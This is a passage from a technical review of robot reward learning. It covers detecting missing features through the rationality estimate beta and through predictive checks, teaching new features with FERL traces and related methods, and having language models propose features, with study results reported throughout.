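Bobu and colleagues then tested the reduced update with 12 participants, ten of whom had a technical background. The arm either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and the feature that needed correcting was either on the robot's list or missing from it. Each participant did all four of the resulting tasks with both the full and the reduced update. The researchers showed participants the desired motion beforehand, so everyone was teaching the same motion.

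They measured regret as the difference between the features of the arm's actual route and those of the desired one, which is not the same as lost reward. When the feature was missing, the reduced update led to significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and the weights fluctuated less (p = 0.0025). When the feature was on the list, regret did not differ significantly between the two updates (p = 0.9991).

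In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the reduced update. The published p-value is 0.0046, but the test statistic, F(1,7) = 9.15, corresponds to about 0.02. Participants did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted, which is consistent with a method that prevents incorrect learning but does not teach the robot what people want.

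### From pushes to comparisons

The same reasoning applies to preference questions. Take the three routes past the laptop, with true weights of 0.5 on speed, 0.5 on closeness to the table and 1 on clearance. Route B beats route C by 0.1 under every weighting in the program's model. A person with the true weights prefers C by 0.9, and with $\beta = 10$ will almost certainly pick C ten times out of ten. The model gives these answers the following probabilities, which are the same for every weighting:

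| $\beta$ | Probability of picking C once | Probability of picking C ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.000002 |

The ten answers are about 500 times as likely under random choice as under $\beta = 10$. If the program starts by treating the nine values of $\beta$ from the demonstration study as equally likely, it ends up assigning a probability of 0.83 to $\beta$ being 0.3 or lower. No weighting fits the answers better than any other, so the alarm goes off.

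But the program has to ask "B or C?" first, and with $\beta$ fixed, that question scores zero. The other two questions don't help, because if the person consistently picks B over A and C over A, any speed weight below one half explains both answers, and the program has no reason to lower $\beta$.

Treating $\beta$ as unknown raises the information gain of "B or C?" slightly, to 0.15 bits if the nine values are equally likely, because the answer now carries information about $\beta$. The other two questions score 0.27 bits each, so the program still ranks "B or C?" last. The expected value of information for "B or C?" remains zero, since learning only about $\beta$ does not change which route is best.

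Other preferences can reveal the gap without that question. With true weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 1, the person prefers A to B and C to A. The first preference requires a speed weight above 0.6 and the second requires one below 0.5, so no weight fits both. Suppose the program asks each question five times and the person always picks the preferred route. With $\beta = 10$, the best-fitting speed weight gives the ten answers a probability of 0.00006, compared with 0.001 for random choice. This evidence is much weaker than before, but it comes from questions that the program would ask anyway.

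The test is also weak when people's answers are noisy. With $\beta = 1$, a person with the true weights picks C over B only 71 percent of the time, while the model predicts 48 percent. On average, it would take about 200 answers for random choice to fit them 100 times as well as $\beta = 1$.

### False alarms

A person can seem irrational for reasons other than a missing feature, such as carelessness or an arm that is hard to move. In one part of the demonstration study, the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which was a listed feature. The best route under the robot's definition drops straight to the table and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually because this felt more natural. A single demonstration of this kind did not clearly identify the correct weighting, but all twelve demonstrations together did.

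The model of human choice can also be wrong. The 2020 extension acknowledges that the method can't distinguish a low $\beta$ caused by a missing feature from one caused by the assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational. A person who overlooks an option, like the shopper in the peanut example of Freedman and colleagues, could make $\beta$ look low even though the program has every feature that matters.

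Comparisons are especially prone to false alarms because one answer contains little information. Suppose no feature is missing and the person prefers B to C by 0.1. With $\beta = 10$, they will pick C 27 percent of the time. If C is their first answer, the lowest value of $\beta$ fits best under every weighting, and the rule based on the most probable $\beta$ would raise an alarm straight away. A program that learns from comparisons should therefore wait for several answers, or require low values of $\beta$ to fit much better than high ones.

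Also, $\beta$ has no natural scale on which to set a threshold. Its size depends on the units of the features and on the set of possible routes, so a value that is low for one task may be normal for another. The 2020 extension recommends calibrating the threshold on a few simulated routes. For pushes, the researchers had no automatic way to calibrate. They used data from people whom they had told what to correct, and they also had to choose $\nu$. If $\nu$ is very small or very large, $g$ approaches 1 and the robot learns from every push.

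### Missed alarms

The robot can also fail to detect a missing feature when a listed feature happens to explain the input. The researchers repeated the task of keeping the cup away from the person's body, moving the person but keeping the arm's start and end points the same. Some of the routes that avoided the person now also stayed far from the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with a high $\beta$ that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took the shortest path around their own body and ignored the laptop, which gave a low $\beta$. With all twelve demonstrations combined, $\beta$ stayed fairly low, though it was somewhat higher for the laptop weighting.

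A poor fit is harder to detect when the hypothesis space is larger. If the designer in the three-route example allows negative weights, a dislike of speed explains why someone picks C over B, and even ten such answers won't reveal a problem. A neural network can fit almost any single demonstration. Only varied input can then show that no single hypothesis fits all of it. The 2020 extension lists how to ask for such input as an open problem.

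A larger hypothesis space makes a missing feature less likely but also harder to detect. A robot whose reward model has three features can notice from one demonstration that something is wrong, while a robot that uses a flexible network might need dozens and will be confident in a wrong explanation until then.

### What a low beta does not reveal

Correctly detecting that no hypothesis fits does not identify what is missing. The estimate of $\beta$ is low whether the person was thinking of the laptop, a cat or the noise of the motor. The robot may also have the feature already, but it may not work in the current setting. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) studies features that a robot learned in one room layout and that stop working when someone moves an object.

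Suppose a robot learned to avoid a region of the table because a laptop was there. Someone moves the laptop, the robot's arm passes over its new position, and a person pushes the arm away. The learned feature still refers to the old position, so the push doesn't change its value and $\hat\beta$ is low. If the robot treated the low $\hat\beta$ as a sign of a missing feature, it would learn a second laptop feature, then a third after the next move. Lourenço and colleagues warn that a growing list of features can lead to spurious correlations.

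Their test shifts both the planned route and the corrected route back to where the object used to be, and calculates $\hat\beta$ again:

$$\hat\beta_\Delta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\bigl(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*_\Delta\|^2\bigr)}.$$

Here $u^*_\Delta$ is the push that would produce the same feature change on the shifted routes with the least effort, and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. If $\hat\beta_\Delta$ is high for some feature, that feature belongs to the object that moved, and the robot moves the feature along with it. If $\hat\beta_\Delta$ is low for every feature, the robot concludes that a feature is missing.

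In a simulation with a laptop and a vase, both learned features were zero along the original and the corrected route. After the shift, the correction lowered the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6 and left the vase feature at zero, so the laptop feature explained the correction. This is one worked example without human participants, and it assumes that people correct one feature at a time. Lourenço and colleagues leave open how to tell a bad feature list from a bad model of the person.

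### Predictive checks

A low $\beta$ also describes the three-route example poorly. It implies that the person answers at random, but someone who picks C ten times in a row is perfectly consistent. A posterior predictive check, a standard tool in Bayesian statistics, can detect this mismatch. The program draws weights and a value of $\beta$ from its belief, simulates answers to the questions it has already asked, and repeats this many times. If the real answers look unusual next to the simulated ones, the model doesn't fit.

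For "B or C?", the model fits best when $\beta$ is near zero, and even then only about one simulation in a thousand produces ten choices of C. The check therefore fails even after the program has lowered $\beta$. A careless person who answers at random would split their answers about evenly and pass the check. Repeating a question can thus distinguish carelessness from a missing feature, which the estimate of $\beta$ can't do.

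The check also needs fewer answers. With $\beta = 1$, the person picks C 71 percent of the time, and a model set to this rate would fit 100 times as well as the program's model after about 40 answers instead of 200. In practice, the program has to estimate the rate, which takes somewhat more answers.

This check is lenient because the belief has already adapted to the answers it is tested on. Testing on new answers avoids this. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) does so for rankings of language models. It predicts held-out comparisons with both the Bradley-Terry model and the raw win rate for each pair, and treats worse predictions from Bradley-Terry as a sign of misspecification. A robot could run the same test on its feature-based model if it repeated some questions.

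### Recent tests of fit for preference data

Statisticians have recently developed formal tests for paired comparisons, but most of them would not detect a missing feature. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) tests for cycles, such as a basketball team that tends to beat a second team, which tends to beat a third, which tends to beat the first. No set of team scores can reproduce a cycle. The paper's test rejected the hypothesis of consistent scores in all nine NBA seasons it analyzes. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) tests more broadly whether any set of scores can reproduce the observed win rates under a given formula, such as Bradley-Terry. It fits the scores on half of the data, measures the misfit on the other half, and sets the rejection threshold by simulation.

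In Makur and Singh's analysis of human votes comparing chatbots, about 10 percent of random splits exceeded the threshold with only a few models, and about 60 percent did with 21. Scores that fit the votes on a small group of models can therefore fail to fit the votes on a larger one.

Both tests give each item its own free score. The person in the laptop example has a consistent score for each route, which is the true reward, including clearance. Their choices contain no cycles and follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so they would pass both tests, but the program's features can't reproduce those scores.

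Fan, Hou and Yu (2024), in *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores*, test for this directly. In their model, the score of item $i$ is

$$\theta_i = a_i + \sum_j w_j\,\Phi_j(i),$$

where $a_i$ is whatever the listed features leave unexplained. The test asks whether all the $a_i$ are zero. In the laptop example, the true value for route C is 1, its clearance times the weight on clearance, and the values for A and B are zero.

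Three routes are too few for this test because they have only two independent differences in reward, and two unrestricted weights can match any two differences. With two features and one route that has an unexplained part, the method needs at least five routes. It also assumes that most routes have no unexplained part. That would be true if only a few routes went near the laptop, but not if clearance varied across all of them.

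Another approach is to fit a larger model and see whether it fits better. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) simulates comparisons that depend on two measured attributes and compares the fit of models that include both, one or neither. This approach requires someone to have already thought of the second attribute.

Active selection causes a further problem for all of these tests. Fan and colleagues assume that the compared pairs are chosen at random, and Makur and Singh assume that the pairs are fixed in advance, independently of the answers. A program that picks each question based on earlier answers violates both assumptions, so the tests' stated error rates may not hold. Makur and Singh also point out that a test can't judge pairs that nobody has compared. In the three-route example, the program could pass any test based on answers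 to "A or B?" and still have no information about "B or C?". A designer could set aside a few randomly chosen questions for testing and ask each several times, but this would use up some of the answers that active selection is meant to save.

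## Teaching the robot a new feature after a correction

A low estimate of $\beta$ after a push suggests that the robot's features don't explain what the person wants, but it doesn't give the robot a better feature. The robot could ask for full demonstrations and train a neural network on the raw state, but this takes a lot of data. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) had the robot ask only for feature traces, in which the person moves the arm from positions where the missing feature is strong to positions where it is weak. A network learns the feature from these traces. In a longer journal article a year later, Bobu and colleagues extended FERL to robots that start with no features.

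### From a push to a new feature

The original version of FERL works online, while the robot is carrying out a task. Suppose the arm is moving a cup over a laptop and a person pushes it aside. The procedure then has five steps:

1. The robot estimates $\beta$ from the push. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual and carries on.
2. If the estimate is below the threshold, the robot asks for a set of feature traces. The person places the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems safe, then does the same from other heights and in other directions.
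3. A neural network learns a function of the robot's state that is high above the laptop and close to zero where the traces end.
4. The robot adds this function to its list of features with a weight of zero.
5. The robot goes back to the original push, uses the longer list to update its weights, and plans a new route.

With a weight of zero, the new feature doesn't affect how the robot ranks routes, so the traces alone don't change its behavior. They define the feature, but they don't show how much it matters. The push supplies that information. In terms of reward, the new weight becomes

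$$w_{\text{new}} = 0 + \alpha\,\bigl[\Phi_{\text{new}}(\xi_H) - \Phi_{\text{new}}(\xi_R)\bigr],$$

as in the earlier update rule for pushes. The learned feature measures closeness to the laptop. If the push lowers its total along the route by 4 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the weight becomes $-0.4$, and the robot starts to avoid the laptop. Bobu and colleagues update only the weight of the feature that changed most, which after the teaching is normally the new one, because earlier work had shown that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time.

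Once the robot has learned a feature, it can also ask about it. In the example of the three routes past the laptop, "B or C?" scored zero because no hypothesis included clearance. Suppose the robot has now learned clearance, knows that the other two weights are 0.5 each, and considers clearance weights of 0 and 1 equally likely. If people answer without error, "B or C?" now has an information gain of 1 bit and an expected value of 0.05 units of reward. The missing feature has become an underspecified one, which ordinary active learning can handle. This works only if the robot treats the new weight as uncertain. If it is certain that the weight is zero, the question still scores zero. Bobu and colleagues note that other methods, including comparisons, can use the learned features, but their experiments combined them only with corrections and demonstrations.

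### What the network learns from a trace

The robot could instead ask people to rate individual states, but it would need a great many ratings, and people are bad at putting precise numbers on their preferences. A trace requires only an order. If the person moves the arm through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$, the method assumes that the feature never increases along the way. Bobu and colleagues model this with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the feature values of two states in place of the rewards of two routes:

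$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}.$$

The ordering loss adds up how badly the network $\phi$ predicts the order of every pair in which $s$ came before $s'$ in the same trace:

$$L_{\text{ord}} = -\sum_{(s,s')} \log P(s \succ s').$$

This loss is not enough on its own. The network could satisfy it with values that fall from 9 to 8 along one trace and from 1 to 0 along another, even though both traces began directly above the laptop. The start/end equivalence loss therefore compares the starting states of different traces with each other, and likewise their end states:

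$$L_{\text{equiv}} = -\sum_{(s,s')} \bigl[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\bigr].$$

Each term in $L_{\text{equiv}}$ is smallest, at about 1.39, when the two states have equal values, and it rises to 2.25 when they differ by 2. Training minimizes $L_{\text{ord}} + \lambda L_{\text{equiv}}$, where $\lambda$ balances the two losses. The program then rescales the feature so that its weight is comparable with the other features' weights.

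For some features, no path takes the value steadily from its highest to its lowest. One feature in the experiments penalized moving the arm above either of two objects and, less heavily, between them. A trace that starts between the objects starts below the maximum, so the person can label its start or end with a percentage of the feature's range.

A trace of $m$ states contains $m(m-1)/2$ ordered pairs, and $N$ traces add $N(N-1)$ pairs of starts and ends. The traces in the journal article had 31 states on average (the conference paper gives 39). With 31 states each, the totals are:

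| Traces | Ordered pairs | Start and end pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 465 | 0 | 465 |
| 4 | 1,860 | 12 | 1,872 |
| 10 | 4,650 | 90 | 4,740 |

A 30-step trace gives the program 465 pairs of states, while an answer to a question about two routes gives it one pair. The count overstates the advantage somewhat, because all 465 pairs follow from the same 30 steps. But the extra pairs make training less sensitive to mistakes. If the person's hand wobbles and two neighboring states end up in the wrong order, only one of the 465 pairs is wrong.

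Traces order states by the feature's value but don't measure how steeply it falls between them, so the feature's exact shape depends on the network and its training. The person also sets the edge of the area to avoid by deciding where to stop.

### Tests with expert teachers

Bobu and colleagues first provided the traces on their own, using a real robot arm with seven joints. They taught it six features, including height above the table, keeping a cup upright, distance from a laptop, and distance from a person, with more space in front than at the sides. They compared each learned feature with the true one across the arm's whole reach. Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features well. The feature involving two objects was harder to learn, and after ten traces the network had captured only its general shape.

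They then compared FERL with the raw-state network described earlier, which learned from demonstrations through deep inverse reinforcement learning. In each of three tasks, the robot already had two features, one of which didn't matter, and lacked a third. The missing feature was distance from the laptop, height above the table or distance from the person. The deep network had more data, since a demonstration contained 61 states on average.

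FERL's reward was closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested, and its error fell steadily as the number of traces grew. Bobu and colleagues also planned routes between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, and the routes based on FERL's reward scored significantly higher under the true reward (p = 0.0001).

They suggest three reasons for the difference. A demonstration has to teach the robot both what matters and how to weigh it against other things, while a trace teaches only what matters. Traces also cover states that a good demonstration avoids, such as the space right above the laptop. Finally, a trace orders its individual states, while a demonstration gives information only about the whole route.

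In the offline version, the robot starts with an empty list of features. The person teaches each feature in turn and then gives a few demonstrations, from which the robot learns the weights. To learn a reward with three features, FERL used up to 30 traces and three demonstrations, while the deep network used up to 30 demonstrations. FERL's reward was again more accurate overall, but when the reward depended only on height above the table, the deep network's routes were just as good.

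### Tests with novices

Twelve people new to FERL then taught the robot three features, with ten traces for each. Because of the pandemic, they worked in a simulator, where they dragged the arm with a mouse. All had technical backgrounds and had practiced on another feature and seen what the robot learned from it. Their features were much closer to the true ones than an untrained network was. The difference from features taught by experts was not significant (p = 0.096), although Bobu and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the two sets were equally good.

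The novices' features were good enough when the robot lacked only one, but not when it had to learn a reward from nothing:

| What the robot had to learn | Who gave the traces | Accuracy of the reward, compared with deep inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Experts | Better (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001) |
| One missing feature | Novices | Better (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001) |
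| All features | Experts | Better (F(1,535) = 148.8, p < 0.0001) |
| All features | Novices | No significant difference |

The comparison with novices favored the deep network, which learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. Several participants also complained about the mouse, and one wrote that they knew what the robot needed but couldn't produce exactly those traces. Even so, the last row suggests that errors add up when a reward combines several badly taught features.

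The study did not test the hardest part of the procedure, in which a person has to notice a fault, push the arm, and work out which feature prompted the push. The researchers told participants which feature to teach and showed them a picture of the practice feature. Experts gave the pushes and demonstrations that set the weights.

A robot also needs a way to reject a badly taught feature. Bobu and colleagues proposed two checks but did not test them. The robot could re-estimate $\beta$ for the original push, since a useful feature should make that push easier to explain. Or it could show the person the learned feature, or behavior based on it, and ask whether it is right.

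### When the object moves

The laptop feature takes the laptop's position as one of its inputs. But if the laptop stays in one place in every trace, the network cannot distinguish distance from the laptop from distance to a spot on the table. Bobu and colleagues therefore gave traces with the laptop in several positions, and collected 40 for this test instead of the usual 20.

The test by Lourenço and colleagues needs only one push. As described in the previous section, the robot checks whether a feature would explain the push if the feature had moved with the object. If so, the robot evaluates that feature from then on as if the laptop and the arm's hand were both shifted back to where they were in training. The arm's base can't move, so the robot works out which joint positions would put the hand in the shifted place. It then uses the same push again to update the feature's weight. It asks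 for new traces only if none of its features explains the push.

Lourenço and colleagues suggest that the same idea could work for new objects. A robot that sees a phone for the first time could give it a copy of the laptop feature, and later pushes would confirm or contradict this guess. The robot would need to know which objects are alike, or try several possibilities. The method corrects only features that are still tied to an object's old position after it has moved. Shifting a feature won't help if the person taught it badly.

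### Moving the object instead of the arm

An arm that moves away from a laptop also moves away from everything next to it. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tested this in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* with a harmless cup beside the laptop. They trained four models, including FERL's original network, on traces made by moving the arm. All four gave high values to the area around both objects rather than around the laptop alone.

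The FERRET method also accepts traces in which the person moves an object. The robot repeats the same motion while the person slides the laptop away until the motion is acceptable. Only the laptop's position changes, so it must be the reason the motion becomes acceptable. From these traces, a model that describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand learned a feature close to the true one, and the feature still applied when the laptop was in a new position. In this model, moving the laptop left has the same effect as moving the hand right. FERL's network could not connect the feature with the laptop because its inputs contained too little information about the scene. Two graph networks, which had to work out the relations between objects on their own, marked too large an area as risky.

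The graph networks did better than FERL's network when the preference was to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. For this test, Ngui and colleagues added "no preference" traces with a closed cup, along which the feature should stay constant. FERL's network learned the same feature for both cups because it had no information about whether a cup was open. The graph networks had almost no error with the closed cup.

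People can give these traces in extended reality, where a virtual robot can't spill anything and the person can swap an empty cup for a full one. So far Ngui and colleagues have made all the traces themselves and have not run a user study. FERRET also depends on its own list of attributes, such as open, fragile or hot, which the designer has to specify by hand. If the person cares about an attribute that isn't on this list, the model can't learn it.

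A person can also explain in words what a push was for. One physical correction can wrongly change the weights of several correlated features. *QuickLAP* (2025) addresses this problem by combining the push with what the person says, so that when one is unclear, the other can clarify it.

### Lists that only grow

FERL can add features but never removes or changes them. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that this becomes a problem over many corrections. Its method, FLEX, takes typed corrections and uses a language model to add a feature, broaden one (for example, from laptops to all electronics), or remove one that doesn't matter.

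In a simple navigation task, FLEX was tested against a method that could only add features. Routes were scored from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. Both methods scored 1.00 when the robot only needed to add a feature. When it had to broaden a feature, FLEX scored 0.91 and the add-only method scored 0.59. When it needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 and the add-only method scored 0.69.

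In simulated tasks, a robot arm received five corrections in a row, and the objects on the table changed between corrections. FLEX reached a high reward after one or two corrections and stayed there. The add-only method got worse with more corrections, partly because it kept adding features that didn't matter.

Twelve people then used both methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher for task performance, understanding what they meant, and avoiding unintended consequences. However, the researchers told them which preference to teach and showed them the robot's route next to the ideal one, whereas people outside a study have to notice for themselves that something is wrong.

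### Finding out what should not matter

A robot can also fail because it responds to something the person considers irrelevant. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The robot can't tell without asking whether the owner wants it to treat all mugs alike or thinks of the glass object as a cup and doesn't want it fetched.

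In this method, the person first demonstrates the correct behavior once. The program then changes the scene in its own images, for example by turning the glass mug into a ceramic one, and checks what the robot would do. It looks for the fewest changes that bring the robot's actions close to the person's at every step. The result is a counterfactual demonstration, which shows what would have happened in the changed scene. The person sees it next to the failure and says whether the difference should matter. If it shouldn't, the program makes copies of the person's demonstration with every available material and trains the robot on them.

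Peng and colleagues tested the method with 20 people on 12 tasks each, in two grid-like worlds and a simulated tabletop with 29 shapes and 81 colors. People identified the cause of a failure significantly more often when they saw a counterfactual than when they saw only the failure, and the difference was largest on the tabletop. Their answers also reduced the number of demonstrations the robot needed. When the task depended on the property the counterfactual changed, such as going only to the blue object, people correctly rejected the counterfactual 79 percent of the time.

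Without this help, none of five people in a pilot study on the tabletop identified the cause more often than chance. This suggests that a robot shouldn't rely on people to explain its failures unaided. People may still be able to give good feature traces, because FERL only requires them to know why they pushed the arm, whereas the pilot required them to guess why a robot had failed when they couldn't see its workings.

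The program searches through all the properties that it knows about and can edit in an image, but it can't change any others. In some tasks, the cause of the robot's failure was something else, such as a goal in a new place. No edit then reproduced the person's behavior, and the right answer for participants was that none of the listed properties was to blame. That answer is similar to the "none of these" option for preference questions, although it concerns why a robot failed rather than why a person made a choice. It shows that the list is incomplete but doesn't add the missing property.

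### Skipping the features altogether

Mehta and Losey's raw-state networks need no traces, and the person never has to say which feature an input involves. Like FERL, their method gets many comparisons from each input, but it compares whole motions. After a demonstration, the program generates slightly bent versions of it and trains the networks to give the demonstration a higher reward than any of them. After a correction, it trains them to give the corrected part of the motion a higher reward than both the robot's original motion and bent versions of the correction.

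FERL was one of the two feature-based methods compared with these networks. Each of ten simulated people gave one demonstration and 19 corrections, and FERL received ten extra traces for every missing feature. Even with those traces, FERL ended with higher regret than the networks on all three tasks when one feature was missing, and also when the robot started with no features. The networks had no such advantage when the robot had every feature.

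In the tests by Bobu and colleagues, by contrast, FERL clearly beat a network trained on the raw state. The two groups measured different things and also trained their networks differently. Bobu and colleagues used only demonstrations, while Mehta and Losey also used corrections and compared every input with nearby alternatives.

Mehta and Losey also had 15 people teach a real robot arm, each giving two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. Five people taught each task, one of which was to scoop with a cup and then pour it out. The networks had lower regret than two of the three other methods on every task, and than all three on the task of staying away from the person. All of these methods learned without features, so the study doesn't show how well real people would have done with FERL.

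The choice between the two approaches may depend on whether the robot will do other tasks later. A robot that has learned a separate laptop feature can reuse it in another task with a different weight, and a person can inspect that feature. A network that has learned only the overall reward has no separate feature to reuse. If the robot needs to do just one task, and people find it easier to correct the arm than to demonstrate a feature, learning the reward directly could be better.

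### What has to hold

With FERL, the robot learns the right feature only if several conditions all hold. One is that the features it already has can't explain the person's push, because otherwise it won't ask for traces.

The person also has to know what they were correcting. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fair assumption because the person has just intervened. It is less safe when the reason for the correction is vague. Someone might push the arm away because its motion makes them uncomfortable, without knowing whether the cause is the speed, the distance or the noise.

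Even a person who knows the reason for a correction has to be able to vary that feature without changing others. This was impossible with a moving arm when the cup was beside the laptop. The person also has to be able to start where the feature is strongest, which may be a bad place to put a real robot. For example, to teach the arm to keep a cup upright, the person starts with the cup upside down. Features with sharp edges, such as a line the arm must never cross, are awkward to teach because they don't change gradually.

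The feature must also be computable from what the robot records. The networks in the FERL experiments received the positions of the joints and objects, or the orientation of the hand, at a single moment. They could not have learned a preference for slow motion, because speed can't be computed from a single position. More traces would not have helped, for the same reason as with the full and nearly empty cups earlier.

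Above all, someone has to see the fault and correct it. If the arm carries coffee over the laptop at night, when nobody is watching, nobody pushes it. The robot then doesn't estimate $\beta$ or ask for traces, and it takes the same route the next night. The procedure of Lourenço and colleagues even treats the lack of a correction as a sign that a moved object didn't matter. That is reasonable if someone was watching and willing to step in, but the robot doesn't check whether anyone was.

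Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could choose the starting points for traces itself, by training several networks and asking about states where their outputs differ. This would save the person effort, but only after a correction has shown that a feature is missing. Merker and colleagues' robot asks before anyone corrects it, but only about features already on its list. With offline FERL, a person can teach a feature before anything goes wrong, but they have to think of the feature themselves.

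## Using language models to propose features and ask open questions

So far, new features have come either from a designer who thought of them in advance or from a person who noticed a fault and taught the missing feature. Language models are another source, because they learn from large amounts of text that contains a lot about what people object to. If a designer describes a robot carrying coffee across a desk, a language model can suggest keeping the cup away from electronics before anyone has to correct the robot by pushing its arm.

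Researchers use language models in three ways. A model can list candidate features before the person has answered any questions. It can also examine behavior that the current features don't explain and name a feature that would. Or it can ask the person open-ended questions, which may bring up something that isn't on any list.

### Listing features before the first question

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) tried this on news recommendation in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. Their method, OPEN, gives GPT-4 a general description of the domain. GPT-4 returns ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. OPEN then uses ordinary active learning to select comparisons by information gain, and GPT-4 turns each one into a readable question with two example articles.

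About 40 people per condition answered questions for five minutes and then chose between real articles in each of 15 pairs. OPEN's belief predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers. OPEN's questions were also more useful than comparisons GPT-4 chose by itself. The experiment did not compare different feature lists, so it doesn't show how much a missing feature would worsen predictions.

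GPT-4 also ranks the features on its list, and the ranking affects which ones OPEN asks about. OPEN starts every weight at an average of zero and multiplies its spread by $1.2 - 0.12i$ for the feature ranked $i$, so the last feature starts with at most a tenth of the spread of the first. Under this starting distribution, the last feature's weight is almost certainly near zero, so choosing questions by information gain will tend to avoid questions about it. Someone whose main interest GPT-4 ranks last is therefore not much better off than someone whose main interest is missing from the list.

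*FaST* (2025) bases its list of features on more data by showing GPT-4o a whole questionnaire with all the possible responses. But the prompt leaves out which responses each person chose, so everyone gets the same features.

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) starts from a list of concepts that the designer supplies and uses a language model to guess their weights. For example, a driver might say they are taking the family on a relaxed weekend trip. The language model takes this statement and ten concepts, such as speed, safety and scenery, and returns several sets of weights. MAPLE assigns higher probability to weights close to these, then updates these probabilities using the driver's answers to comparisons.

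The language model also helps to select the comparisons. The program ranks pairs of routes by how hard the person's answer is to predict. The model then goes down the ranking until it reaches a pair that it expects the person to be able to answer, judging by what they found difficult before. Let $p$ be the share of candidate questions that the person can answer, $Y_1$ the probability that the model accepts an answerable question, and $Y_0$ the probability that it rejects an unanswerable one. If the model can check many candidates, the probability that the chosen question is answerable approaches

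$$\frac{p\,Y_1}{p\,Y_1 + (1-p)(1-Y_0)}.$$

This is higher than $p$ only if $Y_0 + Y_1 > 1$. In a test with road maps, simulated people could answer 64 percent of random questions but only 43 percent of the top-ranked questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a $Y_1$ of 0.72 and a $Y_0$ of 0.62, for which the formula gives 59 percent, and the program reached 58 percent. For the smaller model Mistral 7B, the two rates summed to less than one, so its checks would have made the selection worse.

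The ranking favors difficult questions because of how it measures unpredictability. The program takes the probability of the less likely answer under each weighting and averages these probabilities. This score is highest, at one half, when two routes tie on every listed concept. A pair of routes that differ only in laptop clearance would therefore rank first, as it would under volume removal. But the simulated people couldn't answer when their most important concepts were nearly tied. A language model that learned from their record would probably reject the laptop question too, although a real person could answer it immediately.

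Language made learning faster in most of the tests. In a simulated household with five concepts, the program predicted preferences with an accuracy of 0.92 after five answers when Mistral 7B interpreted the instructions, compared with 0.82 without language. With GPT-4o mini, the accuracy was only 0.83, and the loss from the resulting behavior was nearly three times as high as without language (3.90 versus 1.40), because the model inferred badly wrong weights from certain instructions. Mahmud and colleagues leave out of scope any instructions that the listed concepts cannot express, though they suggest that a language model could add concepts as it generates the weights.

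### Explaining a route that the features cannot explain

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, ask the language model for a feature only when the robot's behavior differs from what a person has demonstrated. Their method, ALGAE, is the add-only method from the comparison with FLEX in the previous section. It repeats a loop:

1. The robot plans the best route it can find with its current features and weights.
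2. GPT-4o receives this route, the demonstration, a description of the task and the scene, and the names of the features the robot already has. It names one new feature that explains what the demonstration did better.
3. GPT-4o writes code that calculates this feature from the robot's raw state.
4. The robot adds the feature to its list and fits all the weights again, so that the demonstrations become as probable as possible under the Boltzmann model.
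5. The robot plans a new route. If it is close enough to the demonstration, the loop ends. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

In the example of the three routes past the laptop, the person demonstrates route C while the robot plans route B. GPT-4o proposes laptop clearance as a feature because C stays away from the laptop. If people demonstrate their best route without error, the weight on clearance must be above 0.1, since C is worse than B by 0.1 on the listed features. Comparisons could now determine how far above 0.1 it is, which the demonstration doesn't show.

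Peng and colleagues removed one feature at a time in simple five-by-five grids and in a simulation of a robot arm carrying coffee. After the robot had learned from demonstrations, they moved the important object and scored the robot's new routes from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best:

| What the missing feature measured | ALGAE | Language model lists all features at once | Language model also sets the weights | Learning from the raw state |
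|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a stove (grid) | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Distance from lava (grid) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Closeness to water (grid) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Distance from a laptop (arm) | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above the table (arm) | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Tilt of the cup (arm) | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Distance from a person (arm) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

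ALGAE did best where the missing feature was an object to avoid or to reach. For distance from a person, it did no better than a language model that wrote the whole reward without seeing a demonstration. These averages come from only three random seeds. When two features were missing, the routes improved with each pass through the loop. Peng and colleagues also tested ALGAE on a four-legged robot with an arm in a real room, where a person gave three demonstrations of each task. One hidden preference was to keep a dripping rag away from a textbook. ALGAE's advantage was larger in this cluttered setting, because the language model on its own included the robot's position relative to every object.

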